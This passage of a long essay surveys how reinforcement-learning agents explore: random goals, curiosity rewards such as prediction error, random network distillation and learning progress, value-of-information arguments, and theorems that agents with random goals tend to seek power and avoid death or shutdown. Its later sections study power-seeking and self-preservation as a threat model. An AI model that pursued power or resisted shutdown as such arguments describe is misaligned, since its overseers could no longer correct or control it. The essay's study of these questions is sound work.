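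The preferences in the Atari tests were not entirely random. The network that described each state slowly copied features from the part of the agent that predicted reward, so the game influenced which differences between states the agent's preferences could depend on. Fully random features gave only slightly worse results.

### One distant goal

Redrawing the preference makes an agent explore by sending it to many places. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave an agent one fixed goal far beyond its abilities. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to move a block to another bin, put a lid on a box or push a peg into a hole. A fourth task was a spiral maze. The agent received an observation of the finished state but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task.

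The agent learns by contrastive learning, which needs only a record of its states and actions in order. It learns one list of numbers, φ, for each pair of state and action, and another, ψ, for each state it might later reach. Training increases the product φ · ψ when the later state did follow that state and action, and reduces it when the two are unrelated. The agent then chooses actions whose φ best matches the ψ of its goal.

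The agent reached the goal for the first time after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It even did better than a version that practised on goals of graded difficulty chosen by people. As Liu and colleagues remark, this should not have worked. Before its first success, the agent has no evidence about what leads to the goal, so its estimates ought to be meaningless.

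The experiment is relevant to curiosity because of how the arm behaved before those first successes. Someone who saw only the early recordings might well think it was playing. It learned to move its hand around, then to nudge and slide the object, then to pick it up. It also flipped the lid over, knocked the peg against the box and pushed the block far away in directions unrelated to the goal. Agents that started from different random seeds learned different techniques. One slid the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it over, another picked it up and dropped it gently, and a third chose between the two according to where the block lay.

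Liu and colleagues said they had no clear explanation. But they found that the method stopped working well when a single network evaluated state, action and goal together, which suggested that the separate lists φ and ψ were responsible.

### What later work found

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supplied most of the missing explanation. It showed that, under an assumption about how well the training succeeds, the agent behaves as if it received a hidden reward of ψ(*s*) · ψ(*g*), which measures how closely the agent's representation of a state *s* resembles its representation of the goal *g*. At first the agent can hardly tell any states apart, so they all resemble the goal. Training then has to separate the states it has visited. What those states all share with the goal doesn't help separate them and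 takes up space in the fixed-length list of numbers that represents each state, so training removes it. Places where the agent has searched without success therefore stop resembling the goal, and it moves on to places that still do. Once it reaches the goal, the states along the successful path come to resemble the goal more closely, so it follows that path again.

Bastankhah and colleagues also found that the exploration depends on the representation being low-rank, meaning roughly that the agent has to describe many states with few numbers. The exploration does not depend on neural networks, since it also appeared in a version that stored its numbers in a simple table, both in a small four-room maze and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

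The theory does not fit every result equally well. In a 2024 test, Liu and colleagues gave a maze agent a goal it could not reach. The agent got stuck trying to reach it and left much of the maze unvisited, although the theory, which came later, predicts that an area should lose its appeal when the agent fails to find the goal there. The mathematical argument assumes that the goal's description stays fixed while the descriptions of other states change. Bastankhah and colleagues consider this realistic when the goal is far from the states being explored, but it might not hold for an unreachable goal just behind a wall. This matters for random preferences because a random number generator can easily pick an unreachable goal.

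In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), Park, Son and colleagues say it is unclear whether exploring by pursuing a single goal, even with larger networks, is enough for much longer tasks. They added a planner that breaks the way to a goal into intermediate stages and chooses how many to use, and their simulated robot learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. Fixing the number of stages made the results much worse. Two established methods that reward surprise or novelty did not produce the eight-cube tower once in a billion steps. This is strong evidence that pursuing a goal can lead an agent to states that such rewards miss, but Park and colleagues counted completed towers, and an agent can find many new arrangements of cubes without building one.

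### The five marks

None of these agents shows the first mark of curiosity, which is giving something up for information that has no use. The diver gives up a little to open the chest, but only because there might be treasure in it. An agent with random rewards may give up some of its score to reach a room its rewards currently favor, but it would give up just as much for a room it had nothing left to learn about.

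The second mark, aiming at gaps in one's own knowledge, separates the methods more clearly. Randomised value functions and seed sampling both have it to some extent, because the random part of the guess is largest where the agent knows least. The single-goal agent also avoids places it has already searched without success. A lifelong reward lacks this mark, and so does Random Latent Exploration, which draws each new taste regardless of where the agent has been. Mahankali and colleagues suggest favouring unexplored tastes as a possible improvement.

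Several of the agents stop exploring, but mostly for the wrong reason. An agent with a lifelong favourite stops because it has reached that favourite. The single-goal agent explores less once it can reach its goal reliably. The diver comes closest to the third mark, since finding out what the chest contains ends her search, even if it contains a bomb. The agent with redrawn tastes never stops, because nothing it discovers affects which preference it draws next.

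The room with the random screen tests the fourth mark, leaving what cannot be learned. An agent with a permanent preference for the screen would watch it for ever. Mahankali and colleagues tried something similar by making observations random in one small square of their four-room grid, and their agent kept finding states elsewhere. But that agent would leave the puzzle room just as readily, because it leaves when its preference changes, not when it fails to learn. An agent with randomised value functions would stop watching the screen after enough visits had shown that watching it brings no reward. It would leave the panel of lights for the same reason, whether or not it had worked out the rule.

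The robot arm's progress from moving its hand to pushing and then lifting looks most like the fifth mark, going on to new questions raised by the answer, because each skill made the next one possible. But this progress stopped once the arm began to achieve its goal consistently. The number of new positions it moved the object to levelled off, and the method gave it nothing else to find out.

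## How rewards for surprise and learning make a system explore

A curiosity reward, unlike a random taste, depends on what the agent has already experienced, so a room that is rewarding today can give no reward tomorrow. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares many such methods with the behaviour of fruit flies. It distinguishes curiosity rewards from two related families, one that rewards an agent for the variety of its experience and one that rewards it for its competence.

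The puzzle and the random screen in the twenty-room building show how these rewards differ. Suppose an agent visits each of the two rooms five times and scores its prediction errors from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1. Progress is the fall in error since the previous visit.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the puzzle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
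| Progress at the puzzle | – | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Error at the screen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Progress at the screen | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To keep the comparison simple, assume that walking between rooms takes no time.

### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward depends on *n*(*s*), the number of times the agent has been in state *s*. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two versions from earlier work, 1/*n*(*s*) and 1/√*n*(*s*). With 1/√*n*(*s*), the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second and 0.5 on the fourth.

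An agent that counts its visits to rooms leaves the puzzle after one visit, because a second visit is worth 0.71 and any room it has never entered is worth 1. It leaves the screen just as quickly. In the long run it visits all twenty rooms about equally often, whether or not they contain anything to learn. An agent that counts the images it sees never has a reason to leave the screen, because every pattern there is new and its count is always 1.

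In a video game, the exact same image may never appear twice, so counting how often each one has appeared is of little use. One solution is a pseudo-count, in which a statistical model estimates how familiar a state is from its resemblance to earlier ones.

### Rewarding surprise

A prediction-error reward requires the agent to guess what it will observe next. The reward is the squared distance between the guess, *ô*, and the actual observation, *o*:

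*r* = ‖*ô* − *o*‖²

The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent with this reward prefers the screen from the start, by 0.9 to 0.8, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.6 by the fifth visit. It never leaves the screen, because watching never improves its guesses.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe the same trap with an agent that watches leaves in a breeze. They wanted the agent to ignore anything that it cannot control and that does not affect it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this with two networks. The first looks at two successive states and works out which action the agent took between them. To do so, it learns a short description, φ(*s*), that keeps whatever helps identify the action. The second network predicts the next description from the current one and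 the action, and its error provides the reward:

*r* = (η/2) ‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖²

Here *s*′ is the next state, φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward. Leaves do not help to identify the agent's action, so the description tends to omit them. It also tends to omit the screen in the twenty rooms, which changes regardless of what the agent does. The lights on the panel respond to buttons, so they stay in the description, and this agent should prefer the puzzle until it can predict the lights.

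With no reward from the game, Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*. In a three-dimensional maze, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls. But the module has a weakness when the agent's own actions produce the noise. If the agent has a remote control for the screen, for example, the description has to represent pressing the button.

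### Fifty-four environments without a score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested prediction-error rewards on a much larger scale, in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros*, a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two mazes. The agents received no points from the games during training. The researchers used the scores only afterwards, as a rough measure of how much of each game an agent had explored.

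They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that receives it can learn to stay alive for reasons unrelated to curiosity. The agents still learned to avoid dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they earned little reward for surprise there.

Agents using descriptions learned as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module scored more than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using descriptions from a network of fixed random weights did so in 70%. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a longer run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so the agent collected points while looking for surprises. A Mario agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels and found secret rooms. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies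 grew so long that the game program broke down.

Beating random play is a low standard, and some agents failed to meet it in games such as *Ice Hockey*. Burda and colleagues suggest that other agents succeeded partly because game designers reward a player's progress with new things to see. An agent looking for surprises in an environment nobody designed might achieve much less.

### The noisy-TV problem

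Those games had little randomness for an agent to get stuck on, so Burda and colleagues built an environment with more. They started with a maze of nine rooms and put a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. An agent with only this reward never found it. An agent that also got a curiosity reward usually learned to reach that room every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

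The television slowed learning drastically. This is the noisy-TV problem, and a better model of the world does not solve it. Even an agent that knows exactly how likely each channel is cannot predict which will come up, so it keeps earning reward for surprise, and earns more on average the less predictable the channels are. The agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran for long enough. However, the maze contained a task reward that could draw them away from the television, and an agent in free time would have no such reward.

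### Predicting a random network

In the random network distillation paper, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error, and only the first is a good reason to explore. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find the best predictions.

Random network distillation changes what the agent has to predict. One network, *f*, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers. A second network, *f̂*, learns to produce the same list, and its error is the reward:

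*r* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The first network always produces the same list for the same observation, so randomness adds no error to the second network's predictions. The second network can also have the same design as the first, which gives it enough capacity to copy it. The remaining error is mostly on unfamiliar observations.

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which the agent with random preferences barely scored. Agents given only this bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. When Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the game's own points, the average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 400 for one rewarded for errors in predicting the game. The agent rewarded for errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous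 action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not reliably predict which room its next step would leave it in. This randomness created an unintended version of the noisy-television problem.

Once the successful agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stayed unfamiliar because the agent had rarely managed to get into them. The agent also seldom learned to save its keys for the two final doors, because using them earlier brought immediate rewards.

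In the puzzle room, this bonus would shrink as the agent got used to the patterns of lights, even if it had not worked out which button produces which pattern. It is harder to say when the agent would leave the screen. The first network always gives the same response to the same pattern, but the patterns keep changing, and the second network might need to see a very large number of them before it could copy the first one's response to any random pattern.

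### Disagreement and information gain

An agent can also use several models of the world and go where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five models from different starting weights, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's reward is the variance of the models' predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean prediction.

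A dot on the random screen is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Three untrained models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which have a variance of 0.06. After enough training, all three predict 0.5 and the variance is zero. That prediction is still off by 0.5 every time, so a reward for squared prediction error would stay at 0.25. An agent rewarded for disagreement between its models therefore watches the screen until their predictions for it agree, and leaves the puzzle when their predictions for the lights agree. The number of visits this takes depends on how fast the models converge, which we can't work out from the errors in the table.

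Pathak and colleagues point out that some non-random events are as hard to predict as random ones. A robot that pushes a bunch of keys around could not predict where each key will land, so a prediction-error reward might keep it playing with the keys indefinitely.

Disagreement is a fairly cheap substitute for information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. *VIME* (2016) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs about how the world works:

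*D* = Σ *p*new(*h*) log₂ [*p*new(*h*) / *p*old(*h*)]

The sum runs over the possible hypotheses *h*. Suppose an agent thinks that a button is equally likely to control the red light or the green one. The first press shows which light it controls, so the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and a second press adds nothing. The first few patterns on the screen also give the agent some information, because they are evidence that the screen is random. Once the agent is sure of that, further patterns don't change its beliefs, so it has no reason to stay.

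Rewarding information gain is close to what we would want from a curious agent, but it takes a lot of computation. *VIME* needed a network that kept a range of plausible values for each weight, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* concludes that information gain remains hard to estimate efficiently in difficult tasks.

### Learning progress

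Another solution, which Schmidhuber proposed in a second 1991 paper, is to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions. After two visits to each room, this agent has received 0.2 from the puzzle and nothing from the screen. It keeps preferring the puzzle as its progress there falls to 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If the other rooms are bare, it stays until its progress reaches zero. If another room offered a steady 0.12, it would move there after its fourth visit to the puzzle, when its progress had dropped to 0.1.

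The agent must compare its errors only with earlier errors in similar situations. If it subtracted each error from the one before, then walking from the screen, where its error is 0.9, to a puzzle it has nearly solved, where its error is 0.3, would count as a gain of 0.6, and it would learn to keep changing rooms. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) addresses this with a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot starts by treating all its experience as one region, then repeatedly splits it into smaller regions containing similar situations. It records its errors separately for each region and averages them over recent attempts. It usually picks the action that leads to the region where its average error has been falling fastest, and otherwise acts at random.

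In a first simulation, the robot shared a room with a toy that responded to its sounds. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was easy when the toy jumped, because the distance was always about zero, and harder when the toy stopped, because the distance depended on how fast the robot's wheels turned. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot mostly made the toy jump, then mostly made it stop, and seldom made it move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy 2.6 times as fast, on average, as a robot that acted at random.

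### The Playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to hit. The robot could turn its head, bite, and hit things with its leg. It controlled these movements by setting five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the blow. Its three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot was not given the information that biting works only on something within reach, or that it had to look at the swinging toy to detect its movement.

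In the run the paper describes in detail, nobody gave the robot any of the tasks it took up. It began with random movements, then for a while only looked around. Next it bit in all directions, and after that it hit out without looking at anything in particular. Later it spent some time looking at one of the toys, learned to bite the one that could be bitten, and finally learned to hit the other while watching it.

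A run on the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model to imitate the results and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In 34% of runs, the robot went through a period of just looking, then tried both biting and hitting ineffectively before it did them properly. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included one of repeated successful hitting.

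The experiment shows that a reward for progress can lead a robot from easier activities to harder ones without a teacher. But the designers helped a good deal by providing the movements and sensors, and by waiting for the toys to come to rest after each action, so the robot never had to deal with the lasting effects of what it had done. The order of activities also follows partly from the number of settings each one depends on, since biting depends on three and hitting on four.

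### Curiosity rewards in 2025 and 2026

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du offer one that works with images. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to estimate the first network's average error before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

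They compared it with older rewards in a simulated car on a hill. In the noisy version, one of the agent's actions froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers. The table gives the average share of possible states that each agent visited.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
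| Prediction error (Intrinsic Curiosity Module) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The collapse in performance when prediction error is the reward is too large to be chance. Learning progress's lead over disagreement is less certain, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. Without noise, learning progress did worse than both disagreement and prediction error, so it may be a poor choice for a world without randomness. Even so, *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) notes that other recent work on noise has also turned to rewarding improvement.

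A more basic problem is that an agent can fully maximise a curiosity reward and still end up less well informed than it would under another policy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) judge exploration by how well an agent's experience could stand in for what it would have learned by acting differently. They construct a simple environment in which agents that fully maximise certain count, prediction-error or information-gain rewards explore worse than they could, even by this standard alone. We can't tell from one constructed environment how common the problem is, and they also give conditions under which existing rewards do lead to the best exploration.

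Curiosity rewards are also used to train language models to reason. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, a model may write a long chain of steps and receive a reward only if the final answer is correct, and one early mistake can spoil the whole attempt. A model that keeps trying the same approach may never find a better one. *CDE* (2025) therefore adds a bonus for answers to which the model assigns a low probability. The bonus is the average of −log *p* over the words or parts of words in the answer, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each. Three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 give a bonus of about 0.92, using natural logarithms.

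A bonus like this could easily teach a model to write nonsense, since nonsense is improbable too. *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the answer's reward, so an answer with a reward of 0 gets no bonus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable reasoning steps and adds a penalty that stops a few very unlikely words from dominating. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus but filters out isolated spikes and irrelevant computer code to prevent "aimless exploration".

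Older methods do not transfer easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says that plain counts don't work when there are so many possible answers, and that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation are awkward to use with large models because they need extra networks. Its own method uses the language model's internal representations to measure how different an answer is from earlier ones. *MAGELLAN* (2025) is closer to the Playground robot. Its language-model agent estimates its learning progress on each of a large set of goals and practises each goal in proportion to that estimate. It can also apply what it learns about one goal to others with a similar meaning.

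Apart from *MAGELLAN*, these methods for language models reward variety because it helps the model reach a correct answer, so we can learn little from them about what a model would do in free time. Their designers also limit the bonuses, which suggests they would rather the model not explore freely during training.

### The five marks

| Reward | Pays for useless information | Aims at gaps | Stops when answered | Leaves the unlearnable | Goes on to new questions |
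|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | For new places | Partly | No | Only if it counts rooms | No |
| Prediction error | For any surprise | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Random network distillation | For unfamiliar sights | Partly | No | Slowly | Partly |
| Disagreement or information gain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Learning progress | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The more weight a designer gives the curiosity reward, the more task reward the agent will give up for it. If the weight is 0.5, the agent will give up as much as 0.1 of task reward for progress of 0.2 at the puzzle. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a badly weighted bonus can distract an agent from its task and lower its performance. This is a fault to an engineer, but an agent that neglects its task to look into something irrelevant shows the first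 mark of curiosity very clearly.

Learning progress is rated only "partly" for aiming at gaps because it rewards the agent only when a gap is closing. If a puzzle took thirty attempts to show any improvement, the first twenty-nine would look the same to the agent as the random screen, and it would probably give up. A person who knows that a question has an answer may persist much longer.

None of these rewards clearly produces the last mark of curiosity, where what a system learns leads it to investigate something else. The Playground robot switched from biting to hitting because hitting had begun to bring more progress, not because anything it learned about biting led it to investigate the other toy. The explorer of *Montezuma's Revenge* came closer when it used a key to enter a new room, although the game had already linked the key to the room.

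### Is the bonus only another preference?

A sceptic could accept all these scores and still deny that any of the agents is curious, because a programmer wrote the reward and the agent pursues it just as another agent would pursue a favourite room. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that, across the field, an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress still determines what counts as progress, however varied the behaviour. Oudeyer and colleagues would agree with part of this, since they call their robot's curiosity a drive in the same sense as the drive to maintain levels of food or heat.

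The usual reply is that this preference depends on the agent's own experience, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires of any intrinsic reward. If two copies of a learning-progress agent are in the puzzle room and one has already mastered the panel, the newcomer soon earns 0.2 and the expert earns nothing. Two agents with the same fixed preference for that room would earn the same reward, whatever they knew.

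This reply is not enough, because hunger also depends on what has happened to an animal, such as when it last ate, and nobody would call hunger a kind of curiosity. The reward has to depend on what the agent knows. To see which rewards do, suppose someone installs the complete rule for the panel in the agent's model before it first enters the room. A reward for prediction error, information gain or learning progress would be close to zero from the first visit, because the agent has nothing left to find out. A reward based on visit counts would still be at full value, and so would one based on random network distillation, because the agent has never been in the room or seen the lights.

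Even the first group of rewards are preferences, as the sceptic says. But a person's curiosity is also a desire, and one they did not choose. If an agent could not count as curious because somebody or something else gave it the preference, neither could a person.

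## Whether an agent with any goal will seek knowledge

An agent with no curiosity reward may still have reason to find things out, because it needs facts to get what it prefers. If so, the random number generator would not have to pick a preference for exploring, since almost any preference would do. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers some outcomes to others, however arbitrary the preference.
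2. It does not know everything that affects whether it gets them.
3. Knowing more would lead it to better choices.
4. So it will investigate its surroundings, as a curious agent would.

The first premise is true of any seeded preference that ranks some states above others, and the second is true of any agent that is new to a building. The third is a theorem that holds under some conditions. The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because an agent may have a use for some facts but not others.

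### What a look is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved the third premise in a three-page note in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. An agent has a choice of acts, *a*, and several hypotheses about the world, *h*. Its utility, *u*(*a*, *h*), is a number for how good the result of an act would be if a hypothesis were true. If the agent acts on what it already knows, it takes the act with the highest average utility. If it makes an observation first, it can take a different act for each possible result, *e*. The value of the information is the difference between the two:

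*V* = Σₑ *P*(*e*) maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h* | *e*) *u*(*a*, *h*) − maxₐ Σₕ *P*(*h*) *u*(*a*, *h*)

The first part is the average payoff with the observation, and the second is the payoff without it. When observing does not itself reduce the payoff, *V* cannot be negative, because the agent can still do what it would have done without looking. *V* is zero only if a single act is best whatever the agent sees.

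Suppose an object worth 1 to the agent is behind either the left door or the right door, with equal probability, and the agent may open only one of them. If it guesses, it gets 0.5 on average. If it can look through a keyhole first, it always opens the correct door and gets 1. Looking is worth 0.5, so the agent will give up anything less than that to look. A third door hides a ball, which is equally likely to be red or blue, and the agent has no use for a ball of either colour. Seeing the ball wouldn't change which of the other two doors it opens, so it would give up nothing to look, whereas a curious agent would give up something to learn the colour.

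The table adds some cases in between. The last column gives the average information gain, which some curiosity rewards measure.

| What the agent can learn | Payoff without it | Payoff with it | Most it would pay | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the object is, when both doors are equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A hint that is right 80% of the time, when both doors are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.28 bits |
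| Where the object is, when the left door is 90% likely | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| The same hint, when the left door is 90% likely | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 bits |
| The colour of the ball behind the third door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the fourth case, the hint is about the position of the object the agent wants, yet the agent gives up nothing to get it. Even if the hint points to the right-hand door, the object is 69% likely to be behind the left-hand one, so the agent opens the left-hand door either way. An agent rewarded for information gain would value learning the colour of the ball as much as learning the position of the object.

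Good was not the first to prove a result of this kind. Torsell traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of her examples, a card lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and knows that only one in five marked cards is one of these. Both figures are correct for the evidence behind them, and Hosiasson asked why we prefer the second. Part of her answer was that people who bet with more information can expect to win at least as much as people who bet with less.

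The theorem has exceptions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that gives up paperclips to stay ignorant. Yesterday, a predictor that is never wrong gave the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would hand over 1 today, and nothing otherwise. If the agent finds out what the predictor foresaw, it has no reason to hand over the 1, because it already knows whether it received the 100. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If the agent instead gives up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, then on one theory of rational choice it should hand over the 1, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. It ends up with 9.

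According to Wheeler, Bayesians generally accept that every apparent exception to Good's principle involves a hidden drawback to learning. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the principle also does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities. Neither problem weakens the third premise much in the twenty rooms, where nobody is predicting the agent and the probabilities are simple.

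### Random goals and open options

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that very different final goals call for some of the same means, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. As Gallow summarises them, both expect an intelligent agent to try to survive, keep its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whether it wants to calculate the digits of π or put a company's logo on the moon. That list does not mention knowledge separately, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts information, along with resources and cognitive enhancement, as a clear way of increasing an agent's power to pursue its goals.

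In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the thesis for reinforcement learners with random rewards. They define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an agent could get from there onwards, over many random draws of the reward function. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in the better of two places has 2/3. By the same arithmetic, a state from which it can settle in any of the twenty rooms has about 0.95, provided the agent cares about distant rewards almost as much as near ones.

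The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a fork leads left to one place where an agent can stay and right to two. If a set of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right better. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so at least half of all arrangements favour right. In the video game Pac-Man, death leaves the player in a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands, so most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound from a half to three-quarters in a small example, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best choice for Pac-Man.

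The theorem applies to worlds with a finite number of states, all fully observable. The options on one side must contain a copy of the options on the other, or the swap does not work, and the results about death and shutdown assume that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. The most important condition for the argument about knowledge is that the agent must follow an optimal policy, because an agent that already knows the best action in every state has nothing left to find out. Turner and colleagues therefore proved that random rewards tend to favour keeping options open, but this does not directly show whether they favour inquiry.

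An appendix to the same paper addresses the question more directly, with an agent that has not yet learned its way around. The agent can reach five end states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the agent's power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. So knowing its way around is useful to the agent for most random goals.

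An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which one move keeps three end states available, while another leads more directly to two of them. The second move is usually better, because the agent's favourite is one of those two states two times in three.

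Gallow also worked out that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and lead to further choices. Suppose it knows that it will see ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one. It will turn down the first prize nine times in ten, because that prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite. An onlooker who saw it turn down several prizes might think it was curious about what came next, although it knew the whole list from the start. Gallow found no such tendency towards cognitive enhancement, partly because an agent cannot foresee what it would choose with an improved mind. This counts against the broadest claims about self-improvement, but looking behind a door is a much smaller step than enhancing one's mind.

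### When the search ends

Good's formula also predicts when an agent will stop looking. Suppose the generator assigned each of the twenty rooms a lifelong reward between 0 and 1, and the agent learns a room's reward only by entering it. If the best room so far gives *x*, the next one has a probability of 1 − *x* of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (1 − *x*)/2. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − *x*)²/2 per remaining step. With 100 steps left, if trying another room means giving up 1 unit of reward, the trip is worthwhile only if *x* is below about 0.86. With 1,000 steps left, the threshold rises to about 0.96.

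If we ignore the steps it uses on the way, an agent with the lower threshold settles down after about seven rooms on average and never finds out what is in the others. It also learns very little about the rooms it enters. In the puzzle room, it notes the reward and leaves the buttons alone, because the rule behind the lights doesn't affect the room's value to it. An agent with a reward for learning progress would stay and work out the rule.

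*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the same pattern on a vast scale. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use a whole galaxy for a million years to test every plausible recipe, never making the same cake twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe and eat only that from then on. Someone who watched only the first million years would see constant experimentation and might expect it to continue.

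These examples assume preferences about states of the world, such as which room the agent is in or how good its cake is. An agent can also have preferences about whole histories, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* mentions people who pay to go to Paris and then pay to come home. This would be a waste of money if they cared only about where they ended up, but they may have wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that twitches at random might be producing exactly the history it prefers, in which case it would have no need to seek knowledge.

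Random preferences of this kind weaken the case for looking. The example with two doors has eight possible histories, depending on where the object is, whether the agent looks and which door it opens. Suppose each history has its own random value between 0 and 1, and looking carries no penalty. The agent then does better by looking in about 59% of draws. Looking has a slight advantage because the agent can choose a door based on what it saw. But if the agent had many other ways to spend that moment, each with its own random values, looking would seldom be the best choice.

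### Curiosity as an end in itself

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would investigate a great deal, but they deny that it would therefore be curious in the way people are. It could estimate how much each piece of information is worth and seek out the valuable ones without enjoying discovery or caring about knowledge for its own sake.

One objection is that curiosity brings benefits that nobody could have estimated beforehand, as when a person pokes at an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could notice how often such discoveries have happened and adopt a policy for when to investigate. For instance, it might always investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. They see no reason for such a mind to give itself a love of discovery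 as well. They compare doing so to taking a pill to enjoy opening car doors, after which a person might end up opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

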